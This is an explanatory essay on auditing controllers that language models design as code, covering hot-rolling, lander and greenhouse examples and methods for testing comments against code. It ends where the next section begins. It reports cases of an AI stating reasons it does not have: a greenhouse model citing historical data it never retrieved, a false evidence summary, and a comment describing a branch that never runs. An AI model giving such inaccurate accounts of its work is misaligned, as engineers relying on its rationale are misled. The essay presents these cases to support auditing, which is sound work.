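# AI-designed controllers: whether the model's rationale explains the code, and what the code adds to an audit

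## What a language model delivers when it designs a controller

A controller is a program that reads measurements from a machine or an industrial process and chooses the next action. Engineers write most controllers by hand. Researchers have also trained neural networks as controllers, and in the last few years they have had large language models write controllers as ordinary source code, usually in Python, which a simulator then scores. Along with the code, the model delivers a rationale, which includes a summary of the design, comments and sometimes a long record of how the design came about. It reads much like an engineer's design note. Anyone who has to accept, change or reject the controller needs to know how far to rely on the rationale and how much they can determine from the code alone.

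A household thermostat is one of the simplest controllers. It measures the room temperature, compares it with the temperature the occupant has chosen, and switches the heater on or off. The house and its heater are the plant, which is the machine or process being controlled. Heating the room changes the next measurement, which changes the thermostat's next action, so the controller and plant form a closed loop. This loop makes it hard to judge a controller one line at a time. The rule "heater on below 20 °C, off above 20 °C" can switch the heater on and off every few moments when the temperature is near 20 °C, even though the rule looks fine on its own. Real thermostats leave a gap between the two thresholds to prevent this.

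Machine-learning papers usually call a controller a policy. *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (Bosio and Mueller, 2024) models the plant as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, where $x_t$ is the state at time step $t$ and $u_t$ is the action, and the controller as a function $u_t = h(x_t)$. Each step earns a reward $r_t = g(x_t, u_t)$, and the designer wants the $h$ that maximizes the sum $R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$. Bosio and Mueller let $h$ be any Python function, whereas the usual learning approach fixes the form of $h$ in advance, for example as a neural network, and tunes its parameters.

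### The search loop

There are far too many Python functions to search blindly, and a random string of symbols almost never runs. A language model trained on human code narrows the field to programs that a person might plausibly have written. LLM-guided search couples such a model to a simulator. In Bosio and Mueller's version the engineer supplies a description of the task, some starter code (it can simply pick random actions) and a function that computes the score. After that the loop runs by itself:

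1. The search software pastes two earlier controllers into a prompt and asks the model for a better one.
2. A simulator runs the new controller in closed loop with the plant.
3. The scoring function adds up the rewards. Programs with syntax errors drop out here.
4. A database keeps the promising programs with their scores.
5. The next prompt draws on the database, so the model revises the best work so far instead of starting again.

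Bosio and Mueller kept ten separate populations of programs so that the search would not settle too early on one idea. A single run produced on the order of 10,000 programs, and the language model stayed fixed throughout.

One of Bosio and Mueller's tasks was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor that supplies only a sixth of the torque needed to lift it from horizontal. The best program from one run is little more than an if and an else. Within 0.5 radians of upright, it applies a correction computed from the angle and the angular velocity. Anywhere else, it applies full torque in the direction the pendulum is moving, which adds energy to the swing. Bosio and Mueller drop a minus sign in explaining even this short program. They restate the first branch as $u_t = 5\theta_t - 0.9\dot{\theta}_t$, but $\theta$ in their equation of motion is the deviation from upright, so this formula would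 push the pendulum away from upright. The code includes the minus sign when it computes the angle, so it pushes toward upright, assuming that the first two observations are the cosine and sine of the angle, as the arctangent in the code suggests.

The language model is used only during the search, and the finished program runs without it. Other systems consult a model for every action. Some traffic-signal systems, for instance, describe the traffic to a language model at each step, and the model returns a choice of signal and a reason for it. *EvoSignal* (2026), which uses a model to evolve signal programs offline, identifies two problems with such reasons: they do not expose the complete decision rule, and they are not shown to explain the choice faithfully. Moving to code solves the first problem, because the program is the complete decision rule. The second remains, but it now applies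 to the model's reasons for the program's design rather than for a single action.

### The texts and when the model writes them

Several kinds of text can accompany the program:

- A design summary comes before the code. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, have the model describe each new algorithm in a few sentences and only then implement it as a Python function.
- Comments sit inside the code, and the model writes them in the same pass as the statements around them.
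- A later explanation comes from a further request, once the code exists.
- The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. It can run to many pages, and the engineer may never get to see it.
- The search log builds up over the whole run. It can hold prompts, rejected candidates, scores and simulator output. Much of this is not the model's writing at all, so the scores in it do not depend on the model's account of its own work.

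It matters whether the model describes a program before or after writing it. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Comprehensive Exploration in LLM-Based Automatic Heuristic Design*, generate programs for problems such as route planning. They worried that a description written first can end up unrelated to the code that follows, so after each program they make a second, shorter call to the model, asking it to describe the finished function in up to three sentences. This should produce descriptions that fit the code better. But these descriptions are post-hoc explanations, because they come too late to have guided the code. A description written first could have shaped the program, though it may not have.

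### MLES and its four-part record

Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search (MLES) is a good example of what a search can deliver. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested it mainly on two standard simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft on a pad (Lunar Lander) and driving a car round a track from a top-down image (Car Racing). MLES stores four things for every candidate: the code, a "thought" (a short summary of the design intent), the numerical scores, and what the paper calls behavioural evidence, which is usually a picture. For the lander, MLES overlays semi-transparent frames to show the whole descent in one image. For the car, it draws the driven path on a map of the track and marks the car's field of view at regular intervals, so closely spaced marks mean slow driving.

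The picture is there because scores can mislead. The Car Racing score is the share of the track completed, and one controller from a search without pictures got a perfect score even though it left the track on the last turn and needed a large correction to recover. A clean drive would have got the same score, but anybody looking at the path can see the difference.

MLES takes most of its method from Evolution of Heuristics, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Liu and colleagues already stored a description, a code block and a score for each candidate, and they used five standing prompts that asked the model to depart from earlier designs, build on an idea they share, modify one, retune its parameters or simplify it. MLES keeps the first two kinds of prompt. It adds the picture to the modification and retuning prompts and asks the model to analyse it. The pool holds the 16 best candidates, and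 a Car Racing search of about 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini cost around 0.42 US dollars.

For a modification, the prompt asks for, in order, a description of the picture, an analysis of the parent's weaknesses, the core idea in curly braces, and the code. The four-part record has a place for the core idea but not for the analysis. That seems a pity, since the analysis is arguably closer to a reason for the change than the one-sentence idea is.

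When Hu and colleagues removed the thoughts from the prompts, the average score fell by 4.75% on Lunar Lander and 10.04% on Car Racing, over three runs each. This is decent evidence that a parent's thought helps the model write the next program, but not that a thought explains the program stored beside it.

### Three questions in one

An engineer who asks whether the explanation is right may want to know whether it agrees with the code (the program does what the text describes when it runs) or whether it is faithful to the process (the text reports what led the model to write this code). Often, though, the engineer's main concern is whether the design is safe.

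Suppose a model delivers a thermostat controller with the summary "heater on below 19 °C, off above 21 °C, to avoid constant switching", and the code matches the summary. If the model copied both numbers from an example in its prompt and made up the remark about switching to justify them, the summary is unfaithful to the process that produced the code, even though a gap between the thresholds does reduce switching. The design is also unsafe, because if the temperature sensor fails and reports 0 °C permanently, the heater never turns off. Checking the summary against the code or the model's reasoning would not reveal this.

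Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a related distinction between plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has serious consequences, and a fluent design note is plausible almost by default.

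The three questions also need different evidence. Checking agreement requires the rationale and the code. Checking safety requires the code, some knowledge of the plant and a specification (a precise statement of what the controller must always or never do), and an engineer can do it without the rationale. Checking faithfulness requires an experiment. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues that finding out whether a model used its stated reasoning means altering that reasoning and observing the answer.

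A model's text and code may well disagree, at least when the model is weak. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) had four small code models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) write reasoning steps and then C++ functions from requirements documents. In at least half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, their test found no check in the code. The test detects only certain patterns, so it can miss a real check, and the models are far weaker than those people would now choose to design a controller.

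The best Lunar Lander program in Hu and colleagues' paper is a subtler case. The model's thought described more sensitivity to vertical velocity and lower action thresholds, "to enable quicker decisions for stability control". But the side engines in this program fire when a correction signal passes 0.15, up from 0.05 in the initial policy that Hu and colleagues supplied. (The paper does not print the program's immediate parent, which may have had a threshold above 0.15.) The weight on the tilt error also rose, from 0.5 to 1.6. With the main engine idle and no rotation, a side engine therefore fires slightly sooner than in the initial policy, at a tilt error of $0.15/1.6 \approx 0.094$ radians instead of $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$. With rotation and no tilt error, it fires considerably later, at $0.15/1.2 = 0.125$ in the simulator's units instead of 0.05.

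So whether this thought agrees with the code depends on the baseline and on what "quicker" refers to. The program lands safely in the examples that Hu and colleagues show, so the confusion did no visible harm there. The four-part record doesn't show whether the stated idea led the model to these numbers.

### The hot-rolling controller

Landers and racing cars are toy problems. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) applies LLM-guided search to an industrial problem, designing controllers for hot steel rolling in simulation.

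A rolling mill thins a hot steel slab by squeezing it repeatedly between rolls. For each squeeze, or pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove (0 to 50 mm, in steps of 0.1 mm), how long to wait between passes (1 to 120 seconds) and how fast to roll (seven levels). These choices interact. A large reduction saves passes but puts more load on the mill, while waiting cools the steel and lets its grains grow. The slab must finish at a specified temperature and grain size as well as a specified thickness. The nominal job takes a slab from 100 mm to 10 mm, from 1373 K to 1173 K and from a grain size of 200 µm to 12 µm, with at most 30 mm removed per pass.

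The plant is PyRolL, an open-source physics simulator of rolling. Before each pass, the controller receives ten numbers: current and target values for thickness, grain size and temperature, plus rolling force, torque, the limit on reduction per pass and the step count. It also receives an action mask, a list of which actions are allowed. For thickness, the mask rules out any reduction that exceeds the per-pass limit or 70% of the current thickness, or that would take the slab below its target thickness. The evaluation software enforces the mask whatever the controller returns. An episode ends when the slab reaches its target or after 25 passes. If the controller requests a reduction of less than 1 mm, the simulator treats it as a pass in which nothing happens.

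The reward has five parts. The controller loses 5 points for every pass. It earns a bonus for progress on grain size, with unequal penalties for undershooting, and up to 10 points per pass for using the mill's capacity well. At the end, it can earn up to 25 points each for accuracy on grain size and on temperature. Passes that exceed the force or torque limit lose points but are allowed, so a controller can score well and still occasionally overload the mill. The search maximises the average total over eight scenarios, each of which changes one aspect of the nominal job.

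Siboni and colleagues ran 52 separate searches, all but three with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. In each iteration, the model first proposes strategies in plain language, usually three, covering the reduction schedule, waiting times, rolling speed, grain size and the change from rough to finishing passes. It picks one and justifies the choice. It then writes the Python function, with up to three attempts to fix it if it fails to run. The simulator runs the function on all eight scenarios and returns each reward component, the final errors and any mask violations. If the search stagnates for long enough, the next prompt calls for a fundamentally different strategy.

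The model always writes its strategy before the code, and the log preserves it. One 20-iteration search began with "Adaptive Two-Phase: bulk reduction then precision finishing" and had moved on to "Proactive heat conservation via interpass time modulation" by iteration 3. Siboni and colleagues call this a complete reasoning trace. The log does establish the order of events, which a later explanation could not, but there are reasons for caution about treating it as a complete record of the model's reasoning. The prompt contained the full source code of the simulator environment and the reward, along with notes on the metallurgy of the steel, so the model could have written much the same strategy whether it reasoned from metallurgy or worked backwards from the reward formula. Repairs happen after the strategy is written, so the final code can differ from it. The model also did not always see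 its earlier strategies word for word. In 36 of the searches, a model-written summary replaced the older messages once the conversation grew too long. In the other 16, the conversation restarted at every iteration from a knowledge document that a separate "narrator" agent maintained.

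## Requiring code instead of a neural network

Siboni and colleagues' search produced Python because they specified it. Any engineer who commissions a controller can do the same, and the choice determines what there is to inspect. The main alternatives are a neural network trained by trial and error in a simulator, and a language model that stays in the closed loop, chooses every action and logs its reasons.

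| | Trained network | Language model choosing live | Code run without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The weights | Logs of past decisions, rarely the model | The whole decision rule |
| Rerun | Yes | Yes, but the answer may change | Yes |
| Compare versions | By behaviour only | By behaviour and logs | Line by line, and by behaviour |
| Prove | Some properties of small networks | Almost nothing about the model itself | Many properties of the program's own logic |

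### What an auditor can do with each form

Like code, a network's weights determine the action for every input, and anyone with the file can run it again, but nobody can read the weights the way they can read code. The networks that Hu and colleagues trained to compare with their programs have 269,829 parameters for Lunar Lander and about 4.5 million for Car Racing. Each parameter can affect the action in many situations, so comparing two versions number by number is almost useless.

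Proofs are possible for neural networks, at least small ones. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey the tools, which include exact verifiers and learned stability certificates. One kind of certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps decreasing as the plant runs, which proves that the plant settles. Du and Chan report that exact verifiers do not scale to the size of a language model, and that no working equivalent of the certificates exists for a control loop that contains a language model.

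Removing the language model from live decisions does not by itself make a controller readable. In *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (2026), a language model uses plant documents to work out how actions relate to measurements, and a compact neural network then makes every live decision. This avoids the delay of calling a language model at each step, but the decision rule is still a set of weights.

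Live control by a language model can work on systems that change slowly. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model ran heating and ventilation about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning. In *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), Rasheed, Ravik and San gave GPT-4o control of the heater and fan in a real greenhouse, a box about half a metre wide with a live plant inside. For each decision, the model received the target, current and outside temperatures and returned the heater and fan settings with a short rationale. Some versions could also query a database of past experiments or run a predictive model, but even the version without tools followed the target temperature reasonably well.

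The logs from this greenhouse are more useful than the rationales in them. In one case the target was 31.0 °C and the greenhouse was at 28.4 °C. The model's first query found the dates of an earlier experiment, but the second query, which should have fetched the temperatures, never ran. The model set the heater to 75%, switched the fan on and cited "historical data" that it did not have. Rasheed and colleagues point out that anyone who looks at the log can see this, which is true. (The fan was an odd choice too, since it brings in air at 22.6 °C when the greenhouse needs warming.)

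Rasheed and colleagues present another case as a success but don't mention a flaw in it. The target was 30 °C, and the predictive model forecast 30.08 °C at full heat and 28.93 °C at 80% heat. The summary of evidence in the log nevertheless lists 80% as closest to the target. The model chose 80% on the grounds that full heat might overshoot. That decision may be defensible, but the stated evidence for it is false. In both cases, catching the error requires the recorded queries and forecasts, because the rationale sounds plausible on its own.

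A log also covers only the situations that came up. To find out what the greenhouse controller would do at 35 °C, an auditor has to query the model, and Du and Chan note that identical prompts can yield different outputs. The model often runs on a provider's servers, so the auditor can't keep a copy. *When control meets large language models* (2026), another survey, adds numerical errors, inconsistent reasoning and network failures to these problems, and reports very little industrial testing. Du and Chan rate direct control by a language model as offering no guarantees. They prefer to have the model adjust targets and limits while a conventional controller with proven stability runs the plant.

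Rasheed and colleagues suggest a rule against acting unless the query has returned at least one row, which would have prevented the first error. This is a good rule, and it is ordinary code wrapped around the model.

### The text that runs

A rationale can misdescribe the controller, but the code that an auditor reads is the same code that the computer executes. When Bosio and Mueller dropped a minus sign from their pendulum formula, the error did not affect the simulated pendulum because the simulator ran the Python code, not the formula.

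Comments and variable names in the same file don't share this property. Python ignores the comments, and a variable called `safe_speed` can hold any number. For an audit, they belong with the rationale.

Bosio and Mueller's other task shows both the strength of the claim and its limits. A ball hangs on a string from a cup that moves in a vertical plane, and the controller has to swing the ball up and catch it. The best program is about two dozen lines of comparisons. Several of them test whether a position exceeds 0.8, but the cup can't leave a box that extends 0.25 from the centre in each direction, so Bosio and Mueller could remove those branches as unreachable. The remaining rule swings the ball mostly with vertical strokes.

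When they saw in the simulation that the ball was hitting the sides of the cup, they added two lines to the program that slightly lower the cup's target height whenever the ball is more than 0.1 above the cup. In 10,000 episodes with each version, the edited program failed to catch the ball much less often. A change like this to a network would probably have required more training. But they found the fault by watching the simulation rather than by reading the program. The program also doesn't include the size of the box that makes some of its branches unreachable.

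A lot of what determines the behaviour of a controller is outside the listing:

- Libraries. The Car Racing program in Hu and colleagues' paper uses OpenCV, a large image-processing library, to make sense of the camera picture. One short call can stand for a great deal of code that the auditor has not read.
- Surrounding software. The ball-in-cup program outputs only a target position, and a separate low-level controller moves the cup. The software that enforces the hot-rolling action mask is outside the program too.
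- The interpreter or compiler. A plant's control computer may not run Python at all. Somebody then has to translate the program, and the translation is what runs.
- The plant, or the simulator that stands in for it. Siboni and colleagues warn that rewards depend on the simulator version, so they fixed the version and published the full list of software it depends on.

Numerical precision also belongs on this list, because it caused a failure in the hot-rolling study. Siboni and colleagues gave their best program a job outside the range used in the search, rolling a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. The slab reached 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove. The program makes its finishing pass only if the remainder is no larger than the biggest reduction the mask allows, which was 3.4 mm. The remainder was 15 nanometres too large, so the program used its general rule instead and requested a pass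 of 0.5 mm. That is below the simulator's 1 mm minimum, so nothing happened, and the same state repeated until the episode ended.

The comparison in that finishing rule looks sensible, but to predict the stall, a reader would have to know about the tiny error in the thickness and the 1 mm rule, and neither is in the listing. This is not a reason to prefer networks or live language models, which also depend on libraries, rounding and the plant. An auditor of a program can at least start by reading its decision rule.

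Readable controllers are older than LLM-guided search. Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL), from 2018, trained a network, then searched for a program that imitated it. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes the small language PIRL used for a racing game, in which a program could do little more than switch between standard feedback formulas. VIPER, also from 2018, extracted decision trees from networks, and the trees were simple enough to verify formally. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) did much the same with a network that schedules jobs on a computer cluster.

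The tree is the controller only if the engineer deploys it. If the engineer deploys the network and keeps the tree as a post-hoc explanation, the tree can differ from the network wherever the imitation is imperfect. With language models, engineers no longer need a special-purpose language or a network to imitate.

### What code costs in performance

The best direct comparison comes from Hu and colleagues, who tested MLES against two standard ways of training a network. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the network in small steps towards actions that earned more reward. Deep Q-Network (DQN) learns to estimate the future reward of each action and picks the highest. Each method had the same number of simulated episodes and five separate runs. These are the average scores, where higher is better:

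| Method | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, test | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLES (code) | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.07 | 96.36 |
| PPO (network) | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.21 | 94.55 |
| DQN (network) | 1.017 | 0.508 | 79.78 | 71.72 |

The Car Racing scores are percentages. The Lunar Lander score is

$$0.6\cdot\frac{R}{200} + 0.2\left(1-\min\left(\tfrac{C}{100},1\right)\right) + 0.2\,S,$$

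where $R$ is the average reward, $C$ the average fuel use and $S$ the share of successful landings. Hu and colleagues treat a score above 1 as meaning that every landing succeeded. The formula doesn't strictly guarantee this, but it is a fair rule of thumb.

So requiring code led to essentially no loss of performance here. On the lander, MLES was ahead of PPO on the training cases and slightly behind on the test cases. On Car Racing, it was behind on the training cases and slightly ahead on the test cases. The test gaps are small, and Hu and colleagues give no error margins for them, so I would call the comparison a draw.

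Code also had a head start, since MLES began from a hand-written program that already scored 0.629 on the lander, while the networks began from random weights. Without that program, MLES with GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.667 on the lander and 91.96 on Car Racing. With the newer GPT-5-mini, it reached 1.013 on the lander and a perfect 100 on Car Racing, so how much performance is lost by requiring code seems to depend heavily on the model that writes it.

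Combining programs can raise test scores, but it makes the controller less readable. When Hu and colleagues let all 16 programs in the final pool vote on each action, the lander's test score rose from 0.819 to 0.901, above PPO's. An auditor would then have to read 16 programs and work out how their votes combine.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, found a larger gap. Their system, EvoControl, had GPT-4o evolve a 59-line Lunar Lander program using about a million simulated steps, the same number as PPO. The program's average reward was 143.6, against 214 for PPO. But it succeeded, meaning it reached a reward of 200, in 70% of episodes, against 60% for PPO. Guo and colleagues conclude that the code is more reliable on safety-critical metrics.

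Guo and colleagues' figures suggest otherwise. If the reward and success rate come from the same episodes, the 70% of episodes that earned at least 200 contribute at least 140 to the average of 143.6. That leaves at most 3.6 for the other 30%, so the failures averaged $3.6/0.3 = 12$ or less. If the successes averaged 250, the failures averaged about −105, which looks like crashing. On the same assumptions, PPO's failures averaged about 160, which looks more like untidy landings. Guo and colleagues also observe that evolved programs tend to succeed decisively or fail completely. For a machine that can hurt someone, the network's pattern of failure may well be safer.

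The success rates are also close. Guo and colleagues scored each program on ten episodes during the search, and if the 70% comes from a test of that size, the difference from PPO is one landing. They ran PPO with default settings and tested on only one task.

Bosio and Mueller did not train a network for comparison, so their results show that short programs can do these tasks but not how much performance is lost by requiring code. They report that the search took around 10 hours on one GPU, which they attribute to the lack of gradients to guide it. Siboni and colleagues also left out a neural comparison, because the search budgets differ and their formal audit does not apply to networks. Instead, they compared their best program with a simple hand-coded controller. The program scored 55.5 to the hand-coded controller's 41.0 on the eight scenarios used in the search, but it broke force or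 torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-coded controller, on a wider set of 81 cases.

### The case for networks, and what industry has chosen

Advocates of programmatic controllers often argue that these controllers cope better than neural networks with unfamiliar conditions. Rajabpour and colleagues reran several of the experiments behind this argument and found that much of the advantage came from how the original researchers had trained the networks. In the racing game, the original networks lapped their training track in 54 seconds, against 61 for the PIRL program, but crashed on every unseen track, while the program finished them all. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the program did better on these tracks because it drove more slowly, so they halved the weight on forward speed in the reward and trained 30 new networks. Only 13 learned to finish the training track,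 but 76% of those finished one unseen track and 69% finished the other. In a second set, 4 of 15 networks learned the training track, and all four finished both unseen tracks.

They found something similar in a grid-world game. A network given only the sparse information available to the program scored perfectly on large unseen grids in four of five tasks, compared with two for the program. Training a network this way clearly works inconsistently, but the results weaken the idea that code generalises better because it is code. The hot-rolling stall, on a job outside the search range, is further evidence against that idea. The better reason to require code is that people can inspect and repair it.

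Google made that choice for its data centres. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's LLM-guided search system, produced a rule for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines. Let $c$ be the job's processor demand as a fraction of what the machine has free, and $m$ the same fraction for memory. The rule gives each machine the score

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and Borg picks the highest. A job that would take half of a machine's free processor capacity and half of its free memory scores −3. A job that would take 90% of one and 10% of the other scores about −10.1. So the rule avoids lopsided fits, which would leave a machine with memory to spare and no processor to use it, or the reverse. Anyone can check this with a pocket calculator.

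Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google's engineers preferred it to deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and because readable code is easier to debug, predict and deploy. Borg excludes machines that cannot take a job before the rule scores the rest, so a bad score wastes capacity but can't put a job where there is no room for it. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) makes a similar case for factory scheduling, using editable programs that select among rules already used in industry, but it is a research proposal, not a deployment.

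Tesla went in the opposite direction, replacing its modular driving code with a single network that handles the whole task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that the old approach was much easier to debug, but said that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla's engineers had written the old code largely by hand, so the company's decision doesn't settle what a language model could write. It does suggest that code works less well for tasks like driving, where the input is video and nobody can fully write down what good performance is.

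Hu and colleagues propose a compromise for such tasks, in which a network interprets the image and readable code makes the decision. The auditor could then check the decision logic, but not whether the network had interpreted the image correctly. Hot rolling doesn't need this arrangement because its controller works from a short list of named numbers rather than video, which makes the task much more like Borg's than like city driving.

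## Checking the rationale against the code

Python ignores comments, so running a program does not show whether they are right. An engineer can check many of them against the code without asking the model anything further. Checking one claim at a time works best because a sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one.

1. Split the text into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
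2. Find the lines that each claim concerns, including any earlier lines that could stop them from running.
3. Turn the claim into a question with a definite answer. This is usually a test (given these inputs, the output should be this) or a question of reachability (can any permitted input get the program to this line?).
4. Mark the claim true, false or untestable, and keep the test with it.

One counterexample is enough to mark a claim false. A passing test shows only that the claim holds for the inputs tried, and showing that it holds for all inputs takes a proof. "Untestable" means that the code cannot show whether the claim is true, as with claims about how steel behaves or why the model chose a number.

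Claims with a "because" in them are often testable. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests explanations of game-playing programs by having a language model turn each explanation into five hypotheses, each with an edit to the game state and the action that should follow if the explanation is right. If the program supposedly attacks zombies because its health is high, the tester can lower its health and see whether it still attacks. This tests what the finished program responds to, but it doesn't test why a model wrote the program that way.

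### The branch that never runs

Siboni and colleagues print a condensed listing of their best hot-rolling program. Simplified further, the part that sets the thickness reduction works like this:

```
if 0 < remaining <= largest_allowed:
    return a finishing pass that removes everything left
if remaining < largest_allowed:
    # conservative: split into two passes
    reduction = half of remaining
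else:
    reduction = an amount that depends on grain size
```

Here `remaining` is the thickness still to remove, and `largest_allowed` is the biggest reduction the action mask permits. According to the comment, the program splits the last reduction into two gentler passes.

To test this, take the nominal job, with its target of 10 mm and its limit of 30 mm per pass, at the point where the slab is 30 mm thick:

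1. The remaining thickness is 30 − 10 = 20 mm.
2. The mask permits the smallest of three numbers: the 30 mm limit, 70% of the current thickness (21 mm) and the remaining thickness (20 mm). So the largest allowed reduction is 20 mm.
3. The first condition asks whether 20 is above 0 and no more than 20. It is.
4. The program returns a reduction of 20 mm, a wait of 1 second and speed level 3, and the function ends there.

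The slab gets one pass of 20 mm. If the comment were right, the first pass would be 10 mm.

Siboni and colleagues point out that the conservative branch is dead code, meaning code that can never run, because any remainder small enough to enter it has already triggered the finishing pass. Their definition of the mask supplies a second reason. The mask never permits a reduction larger than the remaining thickness, so `remaining` can't be smaller than `largest_allowed`, and the branch requires exactly that. An engineer who deleted the finishing rule to bring the two-pass split into use would find that it still never ran. (A slab already thinner than its target might get through, but the episode ends when a slab reaches its target.)

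A reader can find the error only by comparing the comment with the lines above it as well as the line below. The comment and the line below look correct together, because halving the remainder is a sensible way to split it in two.

A test of the output alone can also mislead. Suppose the slab is 30.05 mm thick, so that 20.05 mm remains. Reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm, so the mask permits at most 20.0 mm and the finishing rule doesn't apply. The program moves on to the rule based on grain size. If the grains are larger than the target size but no more than twice as large, this rule asks for

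$$30.05 \times (1 - e^{-0.4}) \approx 9.9 \text{ mm}.$$

That is almost exactly half of the remainder. A test that checked for "about half" would pass, so the tester might mark the comment true even though the branch had not run. With coarser grains the same rule gives about 16.5 mm, and with finer grains it gives about 2.9 mm. A coverage tool, which records the lines that run, would prevent this mistake.

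On a real mill, an engineer worried about overloading the rolls might be reassured by a comment that labels the branch conservative. But this program violated load limits 13 times, 11 of them for torque. Siboni and colleagues don't report which passes caused the violations, so we can't tell whether the large finishing passes were to blame, but the two-pass split did not prevent them.

Other comments in the listing do better, and some of them need splitting:

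| Words in the comment | What to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "split into two passes" | Whether a slab with steel left to remove can reach the line | False |
| "5-40s" (waiting time) | The wait when the slab is just over 25 K too hot, and when it is 150 K too hot | True where the line runs |
| "slow for safety" | Speed level 2 against the default of 5, then the effect on the mill | "Slow" is true, "for safety" is untestable from the code |
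| "heavy refinement" | The size of the reduction, then the effect on the grains | "Heavy" is true, "refinement" is untestable from the code |

Descriptions that people write need the same check. Siboni and colleagues explain that the program reduces the rolling speed when the force exceeds 70% of the mill's limit. The code sets that limit at 4 million newtons, so the threshold is 2.8 million. Partway through a job, the program chooses level 2 at 3 million newtons and level 5 if the tester lowers only the force to 2 million, so the force does control the speed. The description is right for every pass except the finishing pass. With exactly 20 mm left, as in the trace above, the program chooses level 3 at both forces, because the finishing rule returns before the speed rule runs.

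*DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) gives these faults useful names. An over-promise describes behaviour that the code does not have, like the two-pass split. A direct mismatch is a logical conflict between text and code. An under-promise leaves out something that the code does. Most under-promises are harmless, because a summary has to be shorter than the program. But checking claims one by one won't find them, since there is no claim to check, so the engineer also has to read the code.

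Xu and colleagues also warn that a mismatch doesn't show whether the text or the code is wrong. The model may have meant to split the last reduction and made a mistake. Or it may have chosen a single pass, which avoids the 5-point penalty for an extra one, and left the old branch in place. An engineer can delete the comment and the dead branch without changing what the program does, but somebody still has to decide whether the mill needs the split.

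### Generating tests from comments

Writing tests by hand takes time, and a long search can produce hundreds of programs. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, had a language model write the tests from the comments. Their method works on Java functions:

1. The model reads the comment and lists the properties that a test could check, in the form "when this condition holds, the function does that".
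2. For each property it writes three tests. It sees the function's name and inputs, along with examples of how to set up a test, but not the body of the function. If it saw the body, it might write tests that fit the code instead of the comment.
3. The software runs the tests on the real code and counts passes and failures.

According to its comment, one function returns an empty value when it doesn't recognise a column name. The model wrote a test with an unknown column name, and the function raised an error instead. This test shows a developer exactly which statement is wrong.

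A failed test can also mean that the model wrote a bad test. Kang and colleagues therefore treat each result as evidence. Let $p_1$ be the chance that a test passes when the comment is accurate, and $p_2$ the chance when it is inaccurate. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by $p_1/p_2$, and each failure multiplies them by $(1-p_1)/(1-p_2)$. Taking logarithms, a comment with $n_p$ passes and $n_f$ failures can be ranked by

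$$n_p - w\,n_f, \qquad w = -\frac{\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}}{\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}}.$$

The paper prints the fraction for $w$ upside down. For example, if accurate comments pass 90% of their tests and inaccurate ones pass 80%, $w$ is about 5.9, so one failure outweighs five passes. Kang and colleagues got the best results with $w$ above 10. A high $w$ makes sense because they counted a comment as inaccurate if even one statement in it was wrong, and the true statements in such a comment still produce passing tests.

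The method worked moderately well. On comments by GPT-3.5, it scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of accurate from inaccurate comments. One threshold would have removed 46% of the inaccurate comments while keeping 72% of the accurate ones. This helps in deciding what to look at first, but more than half of the inaccurate comments would remain.

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) adds a step to filter out bad tests. When a test fails, the tool has the model write a new version of the function from the documentation alone, then runs the same tests on it. The tool reports a mismatch only if the original fails a test that the new version passes, and no test passes on the original but fails on the new version. If both versions fail a test, the test itself may be wrong.

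Kiecker and colleagues illustrate this with a function in a widely used Java library that checks whether a text starts with any of several given words. The documentation described the check as ignoring capitalization, but the code is case-sensitive. The function's own code doesn't show this because the comparison happens several calls deeper. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the code and documentation were inconsistent, it usually answered no. In further projects in Java, C# and Rust, the tool found 13 mismatches that nobody had reported, and developers have since fixed 10.

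The same procedure should catch the mismatch between the hot-rolling comment and the code. A test written from the comment would require a first pass of 10 mm when 20 mm remains. The original program would return 20 mm and fail, but a version written from the comment would pass. Controllers like this one are in some ways easier to test than ordinary software because there is no database or user account to set up. It is harder to choose inputs that could occur together, such as a mask that matches the thickness.

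When every test passes, CASCADE reports only that it found too little evidence of a mismatch. It doesn't rule one out, because the test that would have exposed it may be missing.

### How often text and code disagree

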